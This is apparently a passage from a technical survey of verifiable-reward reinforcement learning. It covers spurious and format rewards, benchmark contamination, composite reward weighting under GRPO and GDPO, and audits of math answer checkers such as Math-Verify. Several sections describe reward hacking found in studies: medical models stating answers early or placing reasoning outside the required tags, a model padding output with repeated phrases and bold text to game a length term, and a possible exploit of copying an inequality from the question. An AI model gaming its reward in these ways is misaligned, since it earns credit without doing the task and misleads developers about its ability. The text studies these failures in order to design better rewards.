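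Clipping can't explain the results of Xin and colleagues. They made one update per batch, which should leave nothing to clip, and they repeated the format and length run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping disabled. The average was 55.0 with clipping disabled and 56.8 with it enabled. A format reward can work without the clipping effect because it scores some rollouts higher than others.

A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate was zero on a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems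 were in Qwen's training data.

Wu and colleagues then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the skill. They conclude that the earlier gains came from memorized problems and not from mathematical ability. The first claim is better supported than the second, because a model could be good at competition problems without having a useful habit for long chains of decimal arithmetic, and random rewards would then have nothing to amplify. They also didn't test a format reward on the new problems.

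*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the model and associates particular layers with recalling answers. But it treats a question as leaked if the model answered it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could also have got the question right because it began to use code or to box its answer, so this selection method assumes part of what it's meant to establish.

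Results on newer tests are mixed. On AIME 2025, which postdates the model, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than ground truth changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, much less than on older tests. Xin and colleagues found that format training raised accuracy on the same contest from 3.3% to 16.7%, the same gain as answer matching. This is a rise from one correct answer to five out of 30, so it is weak evidence that format training does more than help the model recall memorized problems.

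The third explanation is that a strong model can improve even when the reward is poor. As Gupta and Joshi summarize the argument, the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal, and spurious rewards also improve models outside the Qwen family. The format results fit this view. Given 64 attempts at each question, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63.3% of AIME 2024 and 94.0% of MATH-500 at least once, so Xin and colleagues argue that training mostly made existing ability more reliable. The Llama model that improved under their format reward had already received extra mathematics training.

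These explanations are partly compatible, since clipping describes how a random reward can change a policy, while memorized problems and mathematical skill are what the policy might move toward. A low starting score probably also contributed. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, which is more than the format reward achieved in 300 steps. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with ordinary prompting and a few worked examples.

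A rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score is therefore poor evidence that a new reward teaches reasoning. This affects much of the field, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family and reporting baselines trained with a random reward and with a format reward.

### A small model that got worse

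In 2026 one experimenter built a small open testbed around Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model about a fourteenth the size of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training set was 100 questions from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. The experimenter prompted the model to reason step by step and put its final answer inside "answer" tags, and sampled eight rollouts per question, each up to 512 tokens.

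With a reward for the tags alone, format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000 in 100 steps, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, by which point compliance was 0.968 and accuracy was 0.060. This is probably because the reward gives the policy no incentive to keep its reasoning, and a short guess reaches the closing tag more reliably than a long calculation that may run out of space. Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed greatly because it already wrote valid boxes 87% of the time and its usual way of reaching them was sound.

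Rewarding only accuracy raised accuracy from 0.258 to 0.335 but reduced use of the tags from 0.390 to 0.062. A reward weighted 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format improved both, raising accuracy to 0.325 and tag use to 0.838.

The testbed also compared three ways of finding the answer in a response. The lenient method can accept a correct number anywhere in the working, the second takes the last number, and the strict method reads only what is inside the tags. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, identified the intended answer in 500 responses. It had agreed with the experimenter's labels on 48 of 50 responses, and the experimenter had mislabeled the other two. F1 in the table combines precision and recall. The last two columns show accuracy after training with each method as the reward. The first of these uses the model's single most likely response, scored by Claude, and the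 second uses sampled responses, scored by the last number.

| Extraction method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy, most likely response | Accuracy, sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Strict tag | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 0.480 | 0.282 |
| No training | | | | 0.460 | 0.265 |

Training with the most accurate extractor as the reward seemed to give the worst results in the first comparison, but not in the second. The first comparison used 50 questions, so scores of 0.320 and 0.460 mean 16 and 23 correct answers. With one training run per method, a gap of seven questions could easily be chance, so the table can't establish which extractor makes the best reward.

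The collapse under the format reward is much harder to attribute to chance. The reported fractions are consistent with eight responses to each of 50 questions, which would mean about 91 of 400 responses were correct before training and 10 afterwards. This single run shows that a format reward isn't always harmless, but not how often such collapses happen or whether the cause was the model's size, the unfamiliar tags, the tiny training set or an unlucky seed.

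Evidence from ten base models suggests that strict format rules are especially likely to harm weak models, even when the reward also checks answers. Zeng, Huang and colleagues trained the models for *SimpleRL-Zoo* in 2025 and found that requiring a boxed answer restricted exploration in those that followed instructions poorly. The requirement lowered the accuracy these models eventually reached and often made their reasoning needlessly long. It denies reward to correct solutions that lack the box, and weak models produce few correct solutions to begin with.

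## Medical questions graded by several reward terms at once

Medical licensing exams often use multiple-choice questions, so a program can grade a model's answer by comparing one letter. But doctors who consult a model also need to be able to follow its reasoning, so developers usually add reward terms for how a response presents that reasoning. A program can compute these terms easily too, but they mostly check where the reasoning appears and very little of its content.

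### The six stages of Med-RLVR

In *Med-RLVR* (2025), Sheng Zhang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on licensing-exam questions without showing it any worked solutions. They prompted it to reason between think tags and then give a letter between answer tags. They used PPO instead of GRPO. The reward was −1 for a response in the wrong format, and otherwise 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

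On this scale, format matters far more than medical knowledge at first. A correctly formatted random guess among four options earns 0.25 on average, 1.25 more than a badly formatted response. Raising accuracy from 25% to 40% adds only 0.15.

Zhang and colleagues divide the training run into six stages. In the first, the model failed to follow the required format. In the second, it followed the format but its reasoning was long-winded, and in the third the reasoning became more concise. In the fourth, the model began to state the answer at the start of the think block. In the fifth, it wrote its step-by-step reasoning before the opening think tag, and in the sixth the reasoning moved back inside the tags.

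Neither shortcut earns a reward for a wrong letter, so the grader works as intended if the designer only wants correct answers. The trained model was about as accurate as a model fine-tuned on the same kind of questions, and about 8 percentage points more accurate than that model on questions from a different source. The shortcuts count as reward hacking only if the designer also wants readable reasoning before the answer, which the reward didn't measure. Many exam questions depend on recalling one fact, so the model may have lost little by stating the answer first.

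### Penalties for early answers and misplaced reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added a penalty for each shortcut:

reward = 1.0 × answer score − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The answer score is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The definition doesn't specify a score for a correct answer in the wrong format, although a successful shortcut can produce one.

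The early-answer penalty uses embedding similarity to compare the text inside the think tags with listed phrases such as "the correct answer is" and "the solution is B". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. Otherwise it is zero. The structure penalty is a fixed amount that applies when too many words come before the opening think tag.

A response with the correct letter, a similarity of 0.8 and a long passage before the tag gets a total of 1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3 if its answer score and the fixed penalty are both 1. A response with careful reasoning and the wrong letter gets 0. The penalties therefore favor tidy correct answers over untidy ones, but a response that takes a shortcut to the right letter still scores higher than one that reasons carefully and gets it wrong.

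Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 US licensing-exam questions from MedQA. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that subtracts a learned prediction of the reward instead of a group's mean. They tested the models on 200 MedQA questions and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader benchmark. The hacking rate is the share of responses with either violation.

| Model | Training | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking rate | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro hacking rate |
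|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| | Without penalties | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| | With penalties | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| | Without penalties | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| | With penalties | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The Qwen results look good, with the hacking rate on MedQA falling from 0.23 to 0.05, or from about 46 responses to 10. The untrained Qwen model scored 0.10 on questions where guessing gives 0.25, so it probably failed to produce a readable answer most of the time, and much of the gain in accuracy may come from format. The Llama results are weak. The Llama model trained with penalties had more violations on MedQA than the untrained model, and on MMLU-Pro it had the lowest accuracy and the highest hacking rate of any version. With 200 questions, though, a difference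 of 0.05 is only ten responses. The baseline is also unclear, because the paper describes the models trained without penalties both as fine-tuned on worked reasoning and as trained with RLVR.

A larger problem is that Tarek and Beheshti measured hacking with the same two detectors that set the penalties. A lower rate shows that the policy learned to avoid the detectors, which it could do without reasoning any better. In a separate comparison, the early-answer detector flagged at most 1% of responses from the model trained without penalties, while the structure detector, which counts words before a tag, flagged 13%. With penalties, the rates were 0% and 2%, so nearly all of the improvement was on the structure detector.

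The early-answer detector probably misses many early answers. In Tarek and Beheshti's own example of the shortcut, the think block is a single sentence that names ketotifen eye drops as the most appropriate treatment. An encoder may place that sentence closer to other sentences about eye treatment than to "the correct answer is". The policy could also avoid both penalties by filling the think block with irrelevant medical facts or by reasoning after the closing tag. The formulas don't cover responses without a think block, and one of the published samples has none.

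Neither penalty tests whether the reasoning is medically correct. In another published sample, the model diagnoses salicylate poisoning even though the question says the patient's salicylate level is normal. It also puts its answer before its reasoning. MedGemma, a medical language model that served as one of two judges, rated the response as compliant. In a comparison by 15 people with no clinical training, the trained Llama model's responses received 74 votes and the untrained model's received 25, with 51 votes for both or neither. The paper's text reports this ratio as more than five to one, but its counts give about three to one.

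A stricter format check could replace the word count. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support decisions about hospital patients, checks the format with a text pattern that matches only if the response starts with the opening think tag. A single word before the tag loses the format reward, but the pattern still allows any amount of text between the reasoning block and the answer block.

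### Adding terms or multiplying them

Tarek and Beheshti's formula is a weighted sum, the usual way to combine reward terms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general version that adds terms for the answer, the reasoning process and the format, and subtracts penalties for unsafe content and length. The alternative is gating, in which a response gets credit for one term only if it satisfies another, which is the same as multiplying the terms when each is scored 0 or 1.

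The two methods can train a GRPO policy very differently. In the table, each group has four rollouts, and a correct answer and a correct format each score 1. The sum gives format a weight of 0.1.

| Rollouts in the group | Sum | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division | Product | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong with format, three wrong without | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.075, −0.025, −0.025, −0.025 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
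| One correct without format, one wrong with, two wrong without | 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | +1.72, −0.42, −0.65, −0.65 | +0.725, −0.175, −0.275, −0.275 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One correct with format, one correct without, two wrong with | 1.1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 | +1.10, +0.89, −1.00, −1.00 | +0.525, +0.425, −0.475, −0.475 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

Every answer in the first group is wrong, but the well-formatted one gets +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would. This happens because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the format term's small weight. Such groups are common when questions are hard, so a policy can spend much of its early training learning to format wrong answers. Multiplying the reward terms prevents this, because every product in the group is 0 and there is no gradient.

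Multiplying also has a drawback, which appears in the other two groups. In the second, the policy finds the correct answer but gets no training signal from it. In the third, training penalizes a correct solution as heavily as the wrong ones because it lacks the tags. This does little harm to a model that nearly always follows the format, but it can hurt weak models, as it did in *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

Strict conditions can remove almost all of the reward signal. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares eight ways to turn the same judge's assessments of 6,000 rollouts into rewards. A pass/fail reward was zero for 99.65% of the rollouts. The other 21 could fall in at most 21 of the 1,000 groups of six, so at least 979 groups would have given the policy nothing to learn from. A reward proportional to the judge's score was above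 zero for 62.2% of rollouts.

*PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of mathematical training with varied prompts, also found that adding simple format bonuses to the other reward terms often worked best. One stricter rule required the response to end within 70 characters of the boxed answer, to stop the model from writing gibberish after it. The rule led to early collapse and much worse performance.

### Keeping the weights meaningful

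Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Dr. GRPO do, gives the weights their intended effect. In the first group, the formatted wrong answer then gets an advantage of +0.075, a tenth of what it would get if it were the group's only correct answer.

It can also make a minor reward term too weak to learn from. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. The table gives averages over five runs.

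| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The reward scales may also have contributed, because the correctness reward had a range six times as wide as the format reward, and there was no longer a division to amplify the signal from groups in which only format varied.

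Their own method, GDPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward term, multiplies it by the term's weight and adds the results. In the first group above, the format term by itself has an advantage of +1.73, which its weight of 0.1 reduces to +0.17. GDPO then rescales these sums across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of terms.

GDPO also distinguishes groups that GRPO treats as equal. With two rollouts and two terms worth up to 1 each, GRPO gives the same advantages for total rewards of 0 and 1 as for 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on both terms. GDPO gives the second pair advantages twice as large. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which adopts GDPO, describes another problem with normalizing the total reward. If one rollout has the right answer in the wrong format and another has a wrong answer in the right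 format, equally weighted terms for correctness and format add up to the same amount for both, so a tiny difference in a third term can determine the advantages.

Even meaningful weights may not set priorities as intended. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on competition mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The division can't fully explain this, because the weights had just as little effect under GDPO. Liu and colleagues propose that the policy learns to give short responses first, whatever the weight, because they are much easier to produce than correct ones.

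Gating worked better here. When only correct responses could earn the length reward, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO, compared with 85.6% before training. Unlike the gate in the table, this one leaves the correctness reward unconditional, so a correct solution still earns it when it is too long.

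### How many terms help

In the bachelor's thesis *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta directly compared simple and complex rewards by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 1,000 GSM8K questions, five times for each of three reward functions. None of the three functions rewarded responses that didn't follow the required format.

| Terms | Weights | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
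| Accuracy, format | 0.8, 0.2 | 48.4% | 287 |
| Accuracy, format, length, repetition | 0.8, 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 | 22.8% | 412 |
| Accuracy, format, length, repetition, step markers | 0.7, 0.05, 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 | 29.9% | 385 |

Three of the five runs with four terms collapsed. Pradipta concludes that simpler rewards work better, but the model with five terms beat the one with four, and the weights changed along with the number of terms. The length term seems a more likely cause than the number of terms. It rises with length for both correct and wrong answers, up to a limit of 500 tokens. If all six answers in a group are wrong but well formatted, a response at the limit gets only 0.04 more from this term than one half as long. But if one response in that group is at the limit, the other five are half as long and nothing else varies, the long one gets an advantage of +2.24. This fits Pradipta's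 observation that the policy learned to write long responses with little content. The thesis is a small study of one model and one dataset, and it is better evidence against this length term than against extra terms in general.

*Gazal-R1* (2025) reports problems with a similar term in a much larger medical model. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained with rewards for accuracy, format and length. The length reward favored short correct answers and long wrong ones, and the model began repeating phrases to increase this reward. The developers added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences, but training still became unstable for a while, and the model put nearly every word in bold before it recovered. Compared with fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning changed accuracy on four medical benchmarks by between −0.4 and +2.3 points. All the training questions were multiple choice, and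 the developers found that the model could reach the correct letter through illogical or false reasoning.

Other recent experiments favor extra reward terms. *StaRPO* (2026) used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model the same size as Pradipta's, and also tested it on GSM8K. It added one reward for consistent transitions between steps and another for the overall direction of the reasoning, and removing either lowered accuracy. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to find the best explanation for a set of facts, combines a correctness reward with two rewards for how the response uses evidence. Removing one of the evidence terms lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 52.1% to 50.3% or 50.2%, depending on which was removed, and lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average by 3.0 or 3.4 points.

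*SurgQ-VLM* (2026) tested its reward on 21,840 questions about surgical videos. Removing any one of the four terms lowered the score by about 1.9 points, which is odd because the secondary terms had weights ranging from 0.05 to 0.3. Something that all the reduced runs shared might explain the equal losses better than the value of each term does. In all three studies, the developers were testing their own reward and had more reason to tune the full version than the reduced ones.

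A reward term can also improve what it measures without improving accuracy. Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors to rewards for passing tests and for length. With GDPO, the share of faulty programs on one set of contest problems fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%. On another set, the share of tests passed fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

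Some reward terms are useful only when combined with another. *ATLAS* (2026) rewards an image-reading model for producing special tokens that stand for visual operations. Without a penalty for overuse, the model produced up to 18.7 of these tokens per response because they earned the bonus.

The largest search over extra terms suggests that their content matters much more than their number. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions for GSM8K. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps with each one added to three basic rewards for format and correctness. The basic rewards alone gave an F1 score of 0.609. The best single addition raised it to 0.787, nearly as high as the 0.795 reached by the best combination. Five additions drawn at random reduced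 F1 to 0.047. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the candidates on the same test questions that they used for the final scores, which probably inflates the best results somewhat. This overlap can't explain the collapse with random terms, but that result comes from a single draw.

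## Four programs that match mathematical answers

Most of the reward functions described so far include a term for a correct final answer. For mathematics, an answer checker usually computes this term by comparing the response's answer with the reference. The comparison is tricky because people write the same quantity as 1/2, 0.5 or 50%.

### From a response to a verdict

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a response ends with "The probability is 0.5." A checker that includes all the usual steps handles it like this:

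| Step | From the response | From the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "0.5." | "1/2" | Two texts to compare |
| Normalization | "0.5" | "1/2" | No more full stop |
| String comparison | "0.5" | "1/2" | Different, so the checker continues |
| Numeric comparison | 0.5 | 0.5 | Difference of 0, so it accepts |
| Symbolic comparison, if the numeric step can't read "1/2" | 0.5 | 1/2 | Difference simplifies to 0, so it accepts |

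Programs usually extract the answer from a box or a pair of tags, or take the last number in the response. Taking the last number gives 0.5 here, but it would give 2 if the sentence ended "0.5, or 1 in 2". A checker that reads only boxes or tags avoids this mistake but finds no answer when the model leaves them out.

Normalization removes differences that don't affect the value, such as spaces, a final full stop, units, and alternative commands in LaTeX, the notation models usually use for formulas. The checker then accepts an answer only if the normalized strings are identical. Some checkers, such as Roitman's example, do only these two steps.

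Numeric comparison turns both texts into numbers and accepts them if they are close enough. It needs some tolerance because 0.333333 isn't exactly 1/3. A common rule is:

accept if |answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ tolerance

Symbolic comparison handles answers that aren't single numbers. An algebra program, usually SymPy, subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. This can show that (a + 5)(b + 2) equals ab + 2a + 5b + 10. Simplification sometimes takes a long time, so developers set a time limit. The default is 5 seconds in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, a checker from a Hong Kong research group, and 30 seconds in CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier*, part of an open-source project for AI agents.

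The full stop can make all three comparisons fail. Imperial College London hosts the code of a typical checker, much of it copied from the release of the MATH dataset. It treats an answer as a number only if Python can convert it to a decimal after any commas are removed. Python can't convert "0.5." with the stop attached, SymPy can't parse it, and the text differs from "1/2". A checker that skipped normalization would therefore give this correct answer no credit.

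### Math-Verify

*Math-Verify*, a free program from Hugging Face, is a widely used answer checker. Its first release on PyPI, the Python package index, was in January 2025, and version 0.9.0 followed in January 2026.

Math-Verify searches a response with a list of text patterns, starting with the most specific. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) lists a complete closing phrase such as "Final answer is 3. I hope" first, followed by "final answer is 3" or a boxed 3, then "answer: 3", and then "answer is 3". If a pattern matches several times, Math-Verify starts with the last match and returns the first one it can convert to a SymPy expression. It then compares that expression with the reference answer, first as text and then numerically and symbolically.

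Hugging Face built Math-Verify to score benchmarks. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company used it to rescore 3,751 models on 1,324 hard MATH problems. The old evaluator had required a fixed closing sentence. Math-Verify credited models with 61 more correct answers on average, a rise of 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek models nearly tripled, because these models usually put answers in boxes, which the old evaluator couldn't read. Hugging Face also lists correct answers that the old evaluator rejected, such as 0.333333 for 1/3. These examples are better evidence of Math-Verify's accuracy than the higher scores, since an overly lenient checker would raise scores too.

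By default, Math-Verify repairs some malformed LaTeX, for example by reading "frac13" as 1/3. In the documentation, Hugging Face recommends stricter settings for training than for evaluation, with these repairs turned off when the result is used as a reward, so that the policy learns to write valid LaTeX.

One rule in Math-Verify exists specifically to prevent reward hacking. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, the checker accepts the interval (1, 2), but if the reference is the interval, it rejects the inequality. Otherwise, a policy asked to solve an inequality could earn the reward by copying that inequality from the question. Unless the developer changes the setting, the rule also rejects a correct solution written as an inequality when the reference is an interval.

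Developers also choose their own numerical settings for Math-Verify. Hugging Face's documentation for OpenEnv, a collection of training environments, sets numeric precision to 5 and rounding to 10, while CAMEL-AI sets precision to 15 and rounding to 6. A paper that only names Math-Verify as its checker therefore doesn't fully specify its reward function.

### An audit with rewritten answers

Esther Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers without anyone judging the results. (Xin, an independent researcher, is not the lead author of *Surrogate Signals*.) Xin rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its value, for example by adding a full stop, and runs the checker to compare it with the original. Any rejection is a proven false negative. Rewrites that do change the value, for example by adding 1, test for false positives in the same way.

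Xin collected 307,420 verdicts using 4,990 reference answers and 43 kinds of rewrite. The table covers only rewrites that keep the answer's value. Its last column is recalculated from the paper's rejection rates.

| Checker | Rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted | Returned a verdict | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from the DeepSeekMath code | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87.0% |
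| Cascade of string, numeric and SymPy comparison | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 41.7% |

Xin says the checkers' scores, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, come from identical inputs, but each score excludes the notations that the checker isn't claimed to handle. The string normalizer's score excludes sets and unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3, all of which it rejected. When all notations are counted, the string normalizer does no better than the cascade, and the gap between the best and worst checkers grows from 41 points to about 46.

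The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them, including all the sets and all the unreduced fractions, because it couldn't parse the notation. If the training program turns a missing verdict into a reward of 0, the policy receives the same signal as from a rejection. But fixing missing verdicts requires a better parser or a second checker, while fixing wrong rejections requires a better comparison. Counting missing verdicts as rejections would also make a checker look better on wrong answers. If it returned no verdict on any set, its false positive rate for sets would be zero.

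The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites. Judging by the rejection rates, nearly half of these disagreements involve notations that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to read. Hugging Face's 2025 documentation recommends combining the two settings for model responses and gives the combination as the default, whereas Xin calls the LaTeX setting alone the default. The combination might accept many of the answers on which the settings disagree, but it would probably still reject a LaTeX one-half followed by a full stop, which both settings rejected.

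Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures, and Xin concludes that the difficulty lies in cleaning up text, not in parsing mathematics. But half of all the tests (15,704 of 31,266) were tests of whitespace and punctuation. The LaTeX setting failed 37.2% of these, about the same as the 37.5% it failed among the 634 tests of sets. A dataset with many sets as answers would produce a different breakdown.

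The whitespace failures are surprising because Math-Verify's documentation lists spaces and dots among the things it cleans up. Some failures may come from how the tests passed answers to the program, since the documentation also requires LaTeX to be enclosed in markers such as dollar signs, and Xin's paper doesn't explain how the tests supplied them. The string normalizer failed only 4.4% of the same whitespace tests, which suggests that most such failures are easy to avoid.

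### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

Xin also tested answers that were wrong by exactly 1. The string normalizer and both Math-Verify settings rejected all of them. The cascade accepted every one whose reference was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. Overall, it accepted 16.0% of 1,287 wrong answers.

The cause is the cascade's relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The largest error it allows is the reference divided by 10,000, so the permitted error grows with the answer. For a reference of 1,000 it is 0.1, and for 9,999 it is 0.9999, just too small to allow a difference of 1. At 10,000 it reaches exactly 1, and 10,001 passes. At a million, an answer can be wrong by 100. (Python's built-in function for this comparison measures the error against the larger of the two numbers, which would move the boundary down to 9,999.)

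This is a systematic false positive, but a policy can't easily exploit it, because its answer must already be within 0.01% of the correct number. The narrower harm is that training would no longer correct off-by-one errors, which come up often in counting problems, when the numbers are large. Egashira and colleagues have tested what models learn under lenient tolerances.

With a smaller relative tolerance, wrong whole numbers still pass, but only when they are larger. The default in HKUST NLP's checker is one in a billion, so an answer that is off by 1 passes only if the reference is at least a billion. But that tolerance by itself would reject 0.333333 when the reference is 1/3, because the two differ by one part in a million. A checker could instead require whole numbers to match exactly and apply the tolerance only to decimals.

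### Checker errors in real rollouts

The audit can't show how much these errors matter in training, because Xin trained no models and the rewrites are synthetic. A real model may almost never end its answer with a stray line break. Of the 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 were also synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade ranks above the string normalizer. All four checkers are open software, so the results may not apply to the private ones that large AI companies use. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a higher average recall on real responses to mathematics questions than either Math-Verify setting achieved here.

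A follow-up, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), used real responses, eight from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to each of 24,998 mathematics questions. Exact string matching gave an average reward of 0.247. The most flexible of four rule-based checkers, which also handled fractions, percentages and reordered sets, gave 0.263. Exact matching therefore gave only about 6% less reward, probably because this model usually wrote its answers in the same simple form as the reference answers.

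The main question in the follow-up was whether checker errors cluster. A few scattered errors among a group's eight verdicts do limited damage. But all eight rollouts answer the same question, so they may share a notation that the checker can't handle. If it rejects eight correct answers, the policy learns nothing from the question.

Xin measured clustering as a correlation, where 0 means that errors are no more likely to occur together than by chance, and 1 means that a checker misjudges either all of a group or none of it. The estimate was 0.530. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this to an effective number of independent verdicts:

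8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70

Eight verdicts would then carry less information about checker errors than two independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.09 for those with trailing spaces, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. For a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.657, though that run was incomplete and used a compressed version of the model.

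These correlations may reflect the questions more than the checkers. Xin acknowledges that pooling easy and hard questions can produce clustering even if errors are independent within each question. Xin also calculated the correlations from the rule-based verdicts, without human labels, and doesn't explain which verdicts counted as errors. If every rejection did, even a perfect checker would show strong clustering, because a hard question often produces eight wrong answers.

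A more direct test was to recompute the GRPO advantages with each of the four checkers. Between any two checkers, at most 0.83% of groups contained a rollout whose advantage changed sign, so switching checkers would rarely have changed whether training encouraged or discouraged a rollout. This comparison doesn't capture errors that all four checkers share.

Xin also had people label 5,556 responses, chosen to cover different notations and cases where the checkers disagreed. No checker was best for every notation. Numeric comparison was right on all answers with units, while exact matching was right on 60%. On answers that ended with a full stop, exact matching was right 84% of the time and numeric comparison 75%. Choosing a checker for each notation, with a small language model among the options, gave 97.1% accuracy on the 55.6% of responses it covered. That accuracy is probably too high,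 because Xin used the same labels to choose the checkers and to test them.

### How far extraction moves a score

The audit's main results are for isolated answers, but a checker normally has to find the answer in a long response. In a side test, Xin put "The answer is" before each answer, and three of the checkers accepted only 28% to 49% of the answers. Not all of those programs are advertised as extracting answers, so the result is more a warning about how developers combine tools than a list of defects.

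Gupta and Joshi, citing *Tulu 3*, report that how answers are extracted can change MATH scores by up to 10 points. For comparison, training with verifiable rewards raised the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's MATH score by 1.7 points, from 42.0 to 43.7. *Tulu 3* used the same flexible extraction method for the reward and the benchmark, so some of that gain could come from the model learning to write answers where the method finds them.

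*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates the effect by scoring one saved set of Qwen3-8B's responses to 1,319 GSM8K questions in three ways. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, requiring a number after four hash signs gave 87.87%, and searching loosely for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%. The loose search presumably scored so low because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

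A difference like this distorts comparisons between models if training changes where they put their answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied base models and versions of them trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, mostly from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. On one multiple-choice science question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gave credit only to the trained model. Across 500 such questions, this extractor showed a gain of 30.6 points from training, while one that also reads answers in plain text showed a gain of 9.8 points on the same responses.

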